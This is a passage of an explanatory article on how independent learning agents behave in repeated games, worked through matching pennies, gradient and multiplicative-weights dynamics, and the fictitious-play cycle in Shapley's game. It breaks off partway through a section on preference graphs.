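# Convergence and oscillation when two independent learning agents play against each other

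## What does it mean for two independent learners to converge?

Learning in games is the study of agents that adjust their behaviour through repeated play against others doing the same. Game theorists have worked on it since 1951, when George Brown proposed a procedure called fictitious play. It now overlaps with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The simplest case has two agents with opposed interests, such as two poker players, or an intruder and the defender of a network. The usual question is whether their learning converges, but the word has several meanings, and a pair can converge in one sense without converging in another.

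### Matching pennies

The standard small example is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each turn a coin to heads or tails in secret and then reveal it. Even wins if the coins match and Odd wins if they differ. Each cell below gives Even's payoff first and Odd's second.

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even: heads | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Even: tails | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. A player may choose at random, and a probability distribution over a player's actions is called a mixed strategy. If Even plays heads with probability p and Odd with probability q, Even's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and Odd's is the negative of that.

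A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opposing strategy. Even's best response is to play heads every time when q is above one half and tails every time when q is below it. Odd's best response is tails when p is above one half and heads when p is below it. If the opponent plays heads exactly half the time, every strategy earns zero. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and the only one in this game is p = q = 1/2.

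Even can guarantee an average payoff of zero by choosing each action with equal probability, whatever Odd does, and Odd can hold Even to zero in the same way. Zero is the value of this game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value. If A is the table of the row player's payoffs and x and y are the row and column players' mixed strategies, the value is v = max over x of min over y of xᵀAy, and swapping the max and the min gives the same number. Some of these games have many equilibria, but the row player's average payoff is v in all of them.

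The duality gap, or exploitability, measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response, so it is never negative and is zero exactly at equilibrium. If p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, Even's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Playing heads every time would raise it to 0.2, a gain of 0.08. Odd's expected payoff is −0.12, and playing tails every time would raise it to 0.6, a gain of 0.72. The gap is therefore 0.80.

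### Learning without a view of the opponent

An independent learner updates its strategy using only its own observations, actions and payoffs. It has no access to the opponent's payoffs or strategy, and the two agents don't communicate. Theorists also call this uncoupled learning. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for such an agent, the opponent is part of the environment. In the setting where the agent has the least information, which Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) consider in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, it may not even know that an opponent exists.

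In its literal sense, self-play trains a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) in both roles. The policy can learn faster because it pools experience from both sides, but the roles have to be symmetrical. In matching pennies they are not, since one player wants a match and the other a mismatch. Many papers also use "self-play" when two independent learners run the same algorithm, even if they share no policy or experience. Albrecht and colleagues call this "algorithm self-play" and use "policy self-play" for training a single shared policy.

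Centralised training gives one controller every agent's observations and lets it choose every agent's action. In its simplest form, this removes the problem of an opponent that changes as it learns, because no learner remains outside the controller. But the controller needs a single number to maximise, and in a zero-sum game the obvious candidate, the sum of the agents' rewards, is always zero.

Independent learners differ in what they see after a round. Under full-information feedback, an agent sees what each of its actions would have earned on average against the opponent's current strategy. If Odd plays heads with probability 0.6, Even sees +0.2 for heads and −0.2 for tails. Under bandit feedback, an agent sees only the payoff of the action it took, often with noise, and can learn about its other actions only by trying them. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*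 (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in between, where each player also sees the opponent's action, as a defender may see which targets an attacker probed. Bandit feedback makes settling in particular harder, because the agent has to keep trying actions it has good reason to think are bad.

### Why the opponent's learning breaks the usual guarantees

Suppose both players open with heads, then repeat their last action after a win and switch after a loss. This crude rule needs only bandit feedback.

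| Round | Even plays | Odd plays | Winner | What heads is worth to Even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | Even | +1 |
| 2 | heads | tails | Odd | −1 |
| 3 | tails | tails | Even | −1 |

After round 1, Even has good reason to stay with heads. But Odd has just lost and switches to tails, so heads now loses for Even. The payoff table hasn't changed. Heads is worth less because of what Odd learned, which depended on Even's action. If Even had opened with tails, Odd would have won and stayed with heads, and heads would have been worth +1 to Even in round 2.

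This change over time in what an agent's actions earn is called non-stationarity. The theory of single-agent reinforcement learning mostly assumes that it doesn't happen. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, an agent moves between states, and fixed rules determine the chances of each reward and next state from the current state and action alone. An agent that tries everything often enough can eventually trust its running average of what an action has earned, because that average approaches a true value. By contrast, Even's average for heads after two rounds is 0, although heads was worth +1 in one round and −1 in the other. Playing more rounds by the same rule doesn't help, because the average stays near 0 while heads is still worth +1 or −1 in each round.

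In general, as Albrecht and colleagues show, the rules of the environment that each learner experiences depend partly on the other agent's policy. Those rules therefore come to depend on the history of play, and the conditions that ensure convergence for one agent are usually not enough to guarantee it for two. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) note in their survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that independent learners may still perform acceptably in practice even if they fail to converge in theory. Albrecht and colleagues also summarise an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) of an idealised form of Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's worth and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The analysis predicts that, with vanishingly small learning steps, this idealised version converges in two-action games whose only equilibrium is mixed,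 provided that no outcome is better for both players than the equilibrium. Matching pennies is one such game. If some outcome is better for both players, the analysis predicts no convergence.

Non-stationarity that comes from the opponent's learning is endogenous, meaning that the two learners generate it while the equilibrium stays fixed. Exogenous non-stationarity comes from a change in the game. Suppose that a match on heads begins to give Even 3 instead of 1, with Odd losing 3. Both players' equilibrium probability of heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the value rises from 0 to 1/3. Two learners that had converged exactly to the old equilibrium would no longer be at equilibrium. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) makes the same distinction, and adds that when the underlying system keeps changing there may be no fixed equilibrium to find, which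 makes changing payoff tables a separate problem. An independent learner may be unable to tell the two sources apart, since in both cases an action that used to do well no longer does.

Most applications have more structure than a single payoff table played repeatedly. In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, there is a set of states, and the players choose actions simultaneously in each one. Their joint choice determines the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Each player tries to maximise the sum of its payoffs over time, with later payoffs counting for less. In a contest over a network, the state might be the list of machines that the intruder already controls. Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the model in 1953, showed that in the two-player zero-sum case every state has a value, much as matching pennies does. A learning opponent is harder to deal with here than in a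 repeated game, because a change in the opponent's policy alters both the payoff from an action and the probabilities of the next state.

### Five claims behind one word

"The learners converged" may refer to the strategies in use, their average, payoffs, a repeating cycle or regret. The strategies in use at the current round are the last iterate, and they converge to equilibrium when their duality gap goes to zero. The average iterate is the average of all strategies played so far, and it can converge even when the last iterate does not. Payoffs converge when the learning curve levels off. Play may also settle into a cycle. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, list three kinds of long-run behaviour for coupled learners: a fixed point, a limit cycle, which play repeats periodically, and a strange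 attractor, on which play stays bounded but never becomes regular. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and it "vanishes" when regret divided by the number of rounds goes to zero.

Four ways of playing matching pennies pull these claims apart.

| Pattern of play | Last iterate reaches equilibrium | Average iterate reaches equilibrium | Mean payoff equals the value | Regret vanishes for both |
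|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat after a win, switch after a loss | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Both alternate heads and tails, in step | no | yes | no | no |
| Both repeat tails, tails, heads, in step | no | no | no | no |
| Even always heads, Odd mixes evenly | no | no | yes | no |

The first pattern continues the three rounds above. In round 4 Odd wins with heads against tails, Even switches, and both are back at heads. Over each cycle of four rounds, each player plays heads twice and wins twice, and neither could have done better with any fixed strategy. Yet the duality gap is 2, the largest possible, in every round. An opponent who knew the rule could beat it every time; the regret vanishes only because both players follow it. Better rules have the same problem. One is multiplicative weights, which scales up the probability of actions that have done well. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence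 Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) cites proofs that several variants of multiplicative weights lack last-iterate convergence, although average strategies under no-regret rules converge in zero-sum games. Simple gradient learners similarly circle the equilibrium.

In the second pattern, each player's long-run frequencies exactly match the equilibrium, yet Odd loses every round. The frequencies don't show this because they measure how often each player chose heads, not when. Standard learners can produce the same mismatch between frequencies and payoffs. *Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) gives an example in battle of the sexes, a coordination game that is not zero-sum. Both players use fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. From a suitable symmetric start, the frequencies converge to the mixed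 equilibrium, where each player's expected payoff is 2/3 per round. But the players' choices are perfectly correlated, and both get zero in every round.

The same authors built the third pattern using a deliberately weak way of forming beliefs, in which each player assumes equal chances for every action that the opponent has used at least a tenth of the time. Both players are then indifferent between heads and tails, so their tie-breaking rule determines what they play. Play repeats perfectly, and the average pair, in which both players choose heads one third of the time, has a gap of 2/3. So a repeating cycle does not by itself imply anything about where its centre lies.

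Most people plot payoffs, but payoffs are perhaps the weakest evidence of convergence. In the last row, Even's expected payoff is zero in every round, which is the value of the game, yet Odd could win every round by switching to tails. Albrecht and colleagues warn that expected returns can level off even though the joint policy meets none of their definitions of convergence. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) shows that when both players in a two-player, two-action game use gradient ascent on expected payoff, their average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium even if their strategies never converge.

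Some implications do hold. If the last iterate converges to equilibrium, the average iterate, the payoffs and the regret all follow. In zero-sum games, vanishing regret for both players also implies that the average iterate converges, and the argument is short. Even's best fixed strategy in hindsight is a best response to Odd's average strategy, and the same goes for Odd. Even's actual winnings are Odd's actual losses, so they cancel when one adds the two regrets, R₁ and R₂. After T rounds, with x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies, this leaves

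Gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂) / T.

A total regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds therefore means the average pair has a gap of 0.01. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) treats this link between regret and the gap as well known, and much of the theory of learning in zero-sum games depends on it. The formula also explains why the averages look perfect in the table's second pattern, where Odd's regret of +1 per round and Even's of −1 sum to zero.

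Hait and colleagues define two measures that fall between convergence of the last iterate and convergence of the average. Random-iterate convergence means that the duality gap averaged over all rounds goes to zero, and best-iterate convergence means that the smallest gap so far does. Last-iterate convergence implies both. Neither implies last-iterate convergence, even for a single agent choosing among slot machines, because methods that occasionally try a doubtful action to learn about it can have very low regret and still play badly now and then, however long they run.

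When a game has many equilibria, the gap can vanish without play settling on any one of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives a game in which the row player earns 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and the column player has a third action that pays the row player 1/4 regardless. The value is 1/4, and any probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4 is an equilibrium strategy for the row player. In a zero-sum game, the frequencies of play under fictitious play always converge to the set of equilibria. Moon proves that when one player's equilibrium set has positive size, as here, and every strategy in it uses all the actions, that player's frequencies never settle at one point if they start outside the set. Their distance to the set still shrinks towards zero, but when they enter it, inertia carries them out again before they can settle. Nguyen, Anagnostides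 and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, also distinguish convergence to the set from convergence to a single equilibrium for the last iterate, and treat the second as the stronger claim.

Which kind of convergence matters, average-iterate or last-iterate, depends on the use. Someone computing an equilibrium, for example for a poker program, can let the strategies oscillate and keep their average, an approach that Nguyen and colleagues describe as central to equilibrium computation in practice. Someone training two agents to deploy them usually has only the last iterate, because strategies represented by neural networks are awkward to average. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) also write in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that the last iterate "reflects the actual decisions made by the learners". The last iterate's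 duality gap is the natural measure to check, but in a large game, finding the best responses that define the gap is itself a hard learning problem.

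## Why do simple learning rules circle the equilibrium in zero-sum games?

Matching pennies is easiest to follow in coordinates centred on its equilibrium. Let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, where p and q are still the probabilities with which Even and Odd play heads. Both coordinates run from −1 (always tails) to +1 (always heads), and the equilibrium is the point (0, 0). Even's expected payoff is xy and Odd's is −xy. A best response would earn Even |y| and Odd |x|, so the duality gap is |x| + |y|.

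### Gradient play, step by step

Under gradient ascent, each player shifts its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff, by an amount proportional to the slope. Even's payoff xy changes with x at rate y, so Even moves towards heads whenever Odd favours heads. Odd's payoff changes with y at rate −x, so Odd moves away from whatever Even favours. If both move at once with step size η, the rule is

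x ← x + ηy, y ← y − ηx,

with the old values on the right-hand side. The new squared distance from equilibrium is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The cross terms 2ηxy cancel because the players' interests are exactly opposed. Each round therefore rotates the pair (x, y) clockwise by a fixed angle, arctan η, and multiplies its distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 rounds. The payoff xy is the same at opposite points of the circle, so it rises and falls about every 31 rounds, in slowly growing swings. A pair that starts at distance 0.1 reaches distance 1, where a probability first hits 0 or 1, after about 463 rounds.

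A smaller step slows the spiral without removing it.

| Step size η | Rounds per turn | Growth in distance per turn | Rounds from distance 0.1 to 1 | Turns from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63 | 37% | 463 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 628 | 3.2% | about 46,000 | 73 |
| 0.001 | 6,283 | 0.3% | about 4.6 million | 733 |

If the step size is divided by ten, each turn around the equilibrium takes ten times as many steps, but reaching the edge takes a hundred times as many. Over a short run with small steps, the path therefore looks like a closed circle. In the limit of continuous learning, the path is exactly a circle. With dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so the path stays on the circle through its starting point.

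Play still spirals outward if one player learns more slowly. If Even's step is η and Odd's is μ, the quantity μx² + ηy² grows by a factor of 1 + ημ each round, so the pair follows a widening elliptical spiral. Taking turns stops the outward drift, but play still doesn't settle. If both players use step η and Odd responds to Even's new strategy, the quantity x² + y² + ηxy stays exactly constant for any η below 2, and the pair goes round a slightly squashed circle. From the point (0.1, 0) with η = 0.1, its distance from equilibrium stays between 0.098 and 0.103 indefinitely. Two agents that don't communicate would need some outside arrangement to take turns.

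The effect of shrinking the step size η over time depends on the schedule. If η = 1/√t in round t, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √(T + 1) over T rounds, so a pair that starts at 0.1 reaches 1 after 99 rounds. If η = 0.1/√t, the same growth takes roughly 10²⁰⁰ rounds, so play can provably drift outward but too slowly for anyone to observe. If η = 1/t, the distance levels off at about 1.9 times its starting value, and the pair keeps circling ever more slowly.

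At the edge, an update can push a player's probability below 0 or above 1. If the players clip probabilities to that range, the clipped probability stays at its limit while the other player's keeps changing. Once the other player's probability crosses 1/2, the clipped one moves away from its limit, and the pair repeats much the same loop.

In 2000, Singh and colleagues analysed gradient play with vanishingly small steps in all two-player, two-action games. Away from the edges of the square of possible strategies, the motion takes two general forms. If one player's slope rises when the opponent plays an action more, while the other player's slope falls, as in matching pennies, the strategies move on ellipses. If both slopes respond in the same direction, the strategies diverge from the mixed equilibrium. This happens when both players want to match, and they end up agreeing on heads or on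 tails. In a zero-sum game, the slopes always respond in opposite directions, unless neither responds at all, so only the elliptical form is possible. If the centre of the ellipse lies outside the square, the edges stop the rotation and play converges.

### Follow the regularised leader

One might suspect that the circling is a quirk of gradient ascent, but it extends to a large family of rules that theorists call "follow the regularised leader". Each player keeps a score for every action, which is the total that the action would have earned so far. A player that always chose the top-scoring action would be using fictitious play. The regularised version is less abrupt. The player chooses the mixed strategy p that maximises

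⟨s, p⟩ − h(p),

where s is the list of scores, ⟨s, p⟩ is their average weighted by p, and h is a convex penalty that is usually smallest at an even mix. Actions that are slightly behind thus keep some probability, and the strategy changes smoothly as the scores do.

The penalty determines the learning rule. The entropy penalty, Σ p log p, gives multiplicative weights, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. A penalty on the sum of squared probabilities gives a form of gradient play. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies the whole family of rules in continuous time, where multiplicative weights becomes the replicator dynamics. This is a standard model of natural selection in which an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

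For matching pennies, the replicator dynamics are dx/dt = (1 − x²)y and dy/dt = −(1 − y²)x. Differentiating the product (1 − x²)(1 − y²) shows that it stays constant over time, so every run stays on the level curve where it began. These curves are nearly circular near the equilibrium and look like squares with rounded corners near the edge.

These learners do very well by the usual standard, which is regret. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in continuous time, a player's average regret after time t is at most Ω/t whatever the opponent does, where Ω is the difference between the largest and smallest values of the penalty. For multiplicative weights with two actions, Ω is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because average regret shrinks to zero, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium, but the strategies they play at each moment keep circling it.

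### Why play keeps coming back

In games with more than two actions, one usually can't draw the orbits, so the claim has to be more general. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that if a two-player zero-sum game has a fully mixed equilibrium, where both players use every action, then almost every run of the continuous dynamics is recurrent. A recurrent run returns arbitrarily close to its starting strategies infinitely often. "Almost every" means that the exceptional starting points have zero volume. The result holds even if the players use different penalties, and it also covers networks of more than two players in which each linked pair plays a constant-sum game.

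The proof uses a fact about volume and a conserved quantity, both of which concern the differences between a player's scores rather than the player's strategy. It uses differences because adding the same amount to all of a player's scores does not change the player's strategy.

As a small ball of starting points in the space of score differences evolves, its volume stays constant. A player's scores rise at rates set by the opponent's strategy, which depends only on the opponent's scores, so no score difference directly affects its own rate of change. The flow can therefore bend and stretch the ball but cannot compress it, and a whole ball of runs cannot collapse to one point. The strategies could still converge if the ball drifted off to infinity, because one action's score would then pull further and further ahead and the player would approach a pure strategy.

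The conserved quantity closes this gap. Let p₁* and p₂* be the equilibrium strategies, s₁ and s₂ the scores, and h*(s) the largest value of ⟨s, p⟩ − h(p) that a player can achieve. Define

G = [h₁*(s₁) − ⟨s₁, p₁*⟩] + [h₂*(s₂) − ⟨s₂, p₂*⟩].

If u is the row player's expected payoff, then G changes at the rate

u(p₁, p₂) − u(p₁*, p₂) − u(p₁, p₂) + u(p₁, p₂*).

The first and third terms cancel because the game is zero-sum. The other two each equal the value of the game, up to sign, because all the opponent's actions earn the same payoff against a fully mixed equilibrium strategy. So G is constant. The points with a given G form a bounded set in the space of score differences, so no run can diverge to infinity.

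Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that these two properties together imply recurrence. Much as in a pigeonhole argument, a moving ball of fixed volume in a bounded region eventually runs out of new space, so it must overlap a place where it has been.

Recurrence does not require exact repetition. Matching pennies has only two score differences, one per player, so fixing G leaves a closed curve and the run is periodic. Rock-paper-scissors has four, so fixing G leaves three dimensions, which is enough for chaos. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found this in 2002 by simulating two players using replicator dynamics in a family of rock-paper-scissors games, including zero-sum versions in which a tie pays one player at the other's expense. According to the summary in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019), the zero-sum games were chaotic, with small initial differences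 growing at a measurable rate.

The size of the orbit depends on the starting point, and a small disturbance moves the pair permanently to a neighbouring orbit. These orbits are therefore not limit cycles, which draw in runs that start nearby.

### Games in which some actions are useless

Many zero-sum games have no fully mixed equilibrium, because some actions do too badly to be played in equilibrium. Suppose Even gains a third action that loses 2 whatever Odd does. Under the replicator dynamics, the probability of that action shrinks exponentially towards zero, and the two players' probabilities of heads and tails keep circling.

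Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, in general, play approaches the set of strategies that use only the actions appearing in some equilibrium. G falls while the players still give weight to other actions, then levels off as that weight vanishes, and play cycles among the remaining actions. If the only equilibrium is a single pair of pure strategies, the learners converge to it because they have no other actions left to cycle among. In all other cases, they learn which actions to use but not in what proportions.

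### The pair as a mass on a spring

Bailey and Piliouras (2019) show in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* that the continuous dynamics obey Hamilton's equations, which describe mechanical systems that conserve energy. Gradient play in matching pennies has the same equations as a mass on a frictionless spring. Even's strategy x is the position, Odd's strategy y is the momentum, and half the squared distance from equilibrium is the energy, a constant of motion.

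The players overshoot the equilibrium just as the mass on the spring overshoots its rest position, where it moves fastest. When Even's strategy is balanced (x = 0), Odd's is at its most lopsided, so Even has the strongest reason to keep moving. Each player reaches its equilibrium strategy only when the other is furthest from its own.

For larger games the correspondence is less direct. The position is the running total of one player's strategies over time, and the momentum is the list of that player's scores. Energy is still constant, so a run that starts away from a fully mixed equilibrium stays at least some fixed distance from it. For the replicator dynamics, the relevant distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it stays constant.

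The same picture explains the outward spiral. A learner that updates in rounds moves in a straight line for a whole step, along the tangent to its current orbit. The points with no more than its current energy form a convex region, so a step along the tangent can't end in that region's interior. Bailey and Piliouras use this to prove that the energy never decreases in discrete time, and the factor 1 + η² in matching pennies is one instance. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) describes multiplicative weights in the same terms and shows that an "optimistic" correction, which extrapolates from the last two rounds of payoffs, makes the energy fall instead.

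### Drift to the boundary

Discrete multiplicative weights multiplies each action's probability by e raised to ε times its payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Its continuous limit, the replicator dynamics, is recurrent, but the discrete rule loses this recurrence even when ε is small. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in games with a fully mixed equilibrium, play moves away from equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some action has probability zero. Their result allows the players to use different step sizes, even decreasing ones, and different rules within the regularised family.

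A short independent proof for fixed steps appeared the same year, by Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*. It follows the quantity

H = −Σ (1/εᵢ) Σ pᵢⱼ* ln pᵢⱼ,

where the first sum is over players and the second over each player's actions. H becomes infinite at the boundary. In each round it rises by an amount proportional to how much the payoffs of a player's actions differ from one another, summed over the players. With every action in use, that amount is zero only at equilibrium. Now suppose that H stayed below some ceiling forever. Play would be confined to a region bounded away from both the equilibrium and the boundary, and in that region the rise per round has a positive minimum. After enough rounds H would break through the ceiling, which is a contradiction. So H grows without limit, and for any threshold, however small,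 there is a round after which some action is always below it. In matching pennies, the product (1 − x²)(1 − y²), which the replicator dynamics hold constant, shrinks towards zero.

Play that approaches the boundary doesn't settle there. Cheung shows that when the equilibrium is unique and fully mixed and the steps are small, the probabilities of at least two actions fall close to zero and recover infinitely often. The recoveries take longer and longer, because an action's score can gain only a limited amount per round and so needs many rounds to catch up once it has fallen far behind. Something similar happens in the regularised form of gradient play, where scores keep accumulating while the strategy is pinned at 0 or 1. For two-action games with a fixed step, *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* proves that the number of rounds grows with the square of the number of completed turns,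 so a hundred turns take on the order of a hundred times as long as ten. Players who clip their strategies in every round don't carry over these accumulated scores, so their loops near the boundary stay about the same length.

### Nearby runs move apart

The spiral also makes runs harder to predict. Cheung and Piliouras return to the ball of starting scores, whose volume the continuous dynamics preserve, and show that discrete multiplicative weights expands it in every zero-sum game except trivial ones, where neither player's best action depends on what the other does. In matching pennies, one round multiplies the area of a tiny patch in the plane of score differences by

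1 + ε²(1 − x²)(1 − y²).

With ε = 0.1, the area grows 1% per round near the equilibrium, enough to double in about 70 rounds. The expansion fades as play nears the boundary. In general, the volume grows exponentially as long as every probability stays above some fixed level. The Lyapunov time, which is how long it takes a tiny distance between two runs to double, is then at most of order 1/ε².

The paper describes this as chaos, which is correct in the technical sense of sensitivity to initial conditions, but an observer would see a smooth and quite regular spiral. In the gradient example with η = 0.1, two nearby runs take about 139 rounds, or more than two full turns, to double their separation. With η = 0.01, they take about 22 turns. The irregular motion that Sato and colleagues found in rock-paper-scissors is different because it occurs even with continuous learning, where volume doesn't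 expand.

A volume argument also shows that play can approach the boundary. Each score changes by at most ε per round, so after t rounds the expanding set fits inside a box whose sides grow linearly with t. The volume of the box is a polynomial in t. A set whose volume kept growing exponentially would eventually outgrow the box, so part of the set must leave the region where the exponential growth holds.

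*Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) takes this argument further. It shows that in almost all zero-sum games, arbitrarily close to any pair of fully mixed strategies, including the equilibrium, there is a starting point from which both players eventually put nearly all their probability on one action each. Under slightly stronger conditions, the players enter and leave such states infinitely often. The proof requires extremely small steps. To guarantee that both players in matching pennies reach 90% probability on one action, ε must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The result is therefore better evidence that this behaviour is possible in principle than that a given training run will show it.

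### When the players sample their actions

So far, each learner has responded to the opponent's exact mixed strategy. Real players draw an action at random and see only the action the opponent drew. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) analyse this case in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, but they still let each player see what each of its own actions would have earned against the opponent's draw.

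A pair that starts at equilibrium stays there with exact strategies but not with sampling, because the first draw favours one action over another and shifts the scores. On average, these random shifts move the players further from equilibrium. If the game has a fully mixed equilibrium with rational probabilities, the share of rounds spent in any region away from the boundary goes to zero, and once the players leave such a region, the expected time until they return is infinite. Bailey and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for small step sizes and almost all two-player games, the players spend nearly all their time close to pure strategies.

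This behavior appears even with ordinary step sizes. In a simulation of matching pennies with ε = 0.1, both players started at equilibrium and played 3,000 rounds. They soon began to stay near one corner of the square for long stretches, then cross quickly to the next, mostly clockwise. A player took only six rounds to go from 37.5% heads to 62.5%. Near a corner, |x| + |y| is close to 2, so the duality gap was close to its maximum most of the time.

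Even so, the learners' average regret seems to fall over time. Bailey and colleagues simulated 90 random games with 10, 20 or 40 actions per player, for 20,000 rounds each, and fitted one player's total regret to a power of t, the number of rounds. The exponents ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and any exponent below 1 means that average regret falls. They attribute this to players getting stuck near corners, where a player barely changes its strategy between rounds and adds almost nothing to its regret.

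## When is a cycle itself the stable outcome?

In a zero-sum game, a small disturbance permanently moves circling learners to a neighbouring loop. When the players' interests are strongly but not exactly opposed, a single cycle can attract play from a region around it, and the players return to it after a small disturbance. The game still has an equilibrium, but play that starts close to it can move away.

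### Fictitious play in Shapley's game

Fictitious play was the first rule to show this behaviour. Both players simultaneously best-respond to the frequencies of each other's past actions, counting every round equally. In zero-sum games, these frequencies approach equilibrium. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gave a counterexample to theorists' conjecture that they would do so in every game.

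Two players, Row and Column, each pick a number from 1 to 3. Row scores 1 point if the numbers match. Column scores 1 point if its number is one below Row's, where 3 counts as one below 1.

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row: 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The players compete for a prize in six of the cells, but both want to avoid the other three, where nobody wins. Shapley's intuition was that fictitious play can fail only if a game mixes competition and coordination in this way. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time, and each earns an average of 1/3 per round.

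Suppose both players open with 1. Column has seen only 1s from Row, so it switches to 3 and starts winning. Row keeps playing 1 until Column's 3s outnumber its 1s, then switches to 3 and starts winning instead. Play continues through six pairs of actions, or profiles, and returns to the first. The table gives the number of consecutive rounds at each profile over three cycles, assuming an indifferent player keeps its current action.

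| Row, Column | Winner | Next change | Lap 1 | Lap 2 | Lap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Row | Column to 3 | 1 | 29 | 315 |
| 1, 3 | Column | Row to 3 | 2 | 44 | 463 |
| 3, 3 | Row | Column to 2 | 4 | 66 | 680 |
| 3, 2 | Column | Row to 2 | 7 | 98 | 998 |
| 2, 2 | Row | Column to 1 | 12 | 145 | 1,464 |
| 2, 1 | Column | Row to 1 | 19 | 214 | 2,147 |

Each run lasts longer than the one before because the losing player responds to the opponent's totals over all past rounds. When a run at (1, 3) begins, Row keeps playing 1 until Column has played 3 more often than 1. At the start of that run, Column's 1s lead its 3s by the length of the run at (1, 1) that just ended, plus the lead its 2s gained over its 3s during the run at (2, 2), because the 1s had to overtake the 2s before the run at (1, 1) could begin. Each run is therefore as long as the previous run plus the run three places back,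 with 3 extra rounds because of ties, as in 214 = 145 + 66 + 3.

In the long run, each stage lasts θ times as long as the one before, where θ³ = θ² + 1. This gives θ ≈ 1.466, the figure Shapley reports. A lap of six stages therefore takes about 9.9 times as long as the lap before.

Because of this growth, even the average of past play never settles. However long the players have been playing, the latest run makes up about 32% of all rounds by the time it ends, enough to shift the frequencies substantially. Even after many rounds, each number's share of a player's past choices keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% instead of settling at a third.

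Both players do better in the cycle than at equilibrium, because they never land on a cell where nobody wins. Each player's average payoff ends up moving between about 0.41 and 0.59. Row still loses 463 rounds in a row in the third lap, because it keeps playing 1 while its opponent plays 3 every time.

Shapley's proof covers a whole class of games with the same ordering of payoffs, and it doesn't depend on how players break ties or whether they move simultaneously. But it allows for exceptional starting points, and *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that certain initial conditions lead to equilibrium. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started both players from random mixed strategies and reached equilibrium about a third of the time in one representative game. That share is surprisingly large for an equilibrium that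 repels nearby runs, and it may depend on the discrete rounds or on that game's payoffs.

James Jordan found the other classic case in 1993, a game in which three players each choose heads (H) or tails (T). In the usual version, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. The only equilibrium is for all three to play H and T with equal probability, but fictitious play instead approaches the cycle HHH, HHT, HTT, TTT, TTH, THH. At each of these profiles, exactly one player wants to switch. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) cites a 1992 example by Cowan in which fictitious play is chaotic.

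### Reading the cycle from a graph

Both games have a structure that is visible without simulation. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, use the preference graph, which has one node for every profile of pure actions. An arc connects two profiles that differ in one player's action. It points to the profile that player prefers, and its weight is the amount the player gains. A sink equilibrium is a set of profiles in which play can follow the arcs from any profile to any other but can never leave the set.

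Shapley's 0/1 payoffs leave some neighbours tied, so suppose that the three cells where nobody wins now cost each player 0.1. The graph has nine nodes and 18 arcs. Six of the arcs form the cycle

(1, 1) → (1, 3) → (3, 3) → (3, 2) → (2, 2) → (2, 1) → (1, 1),

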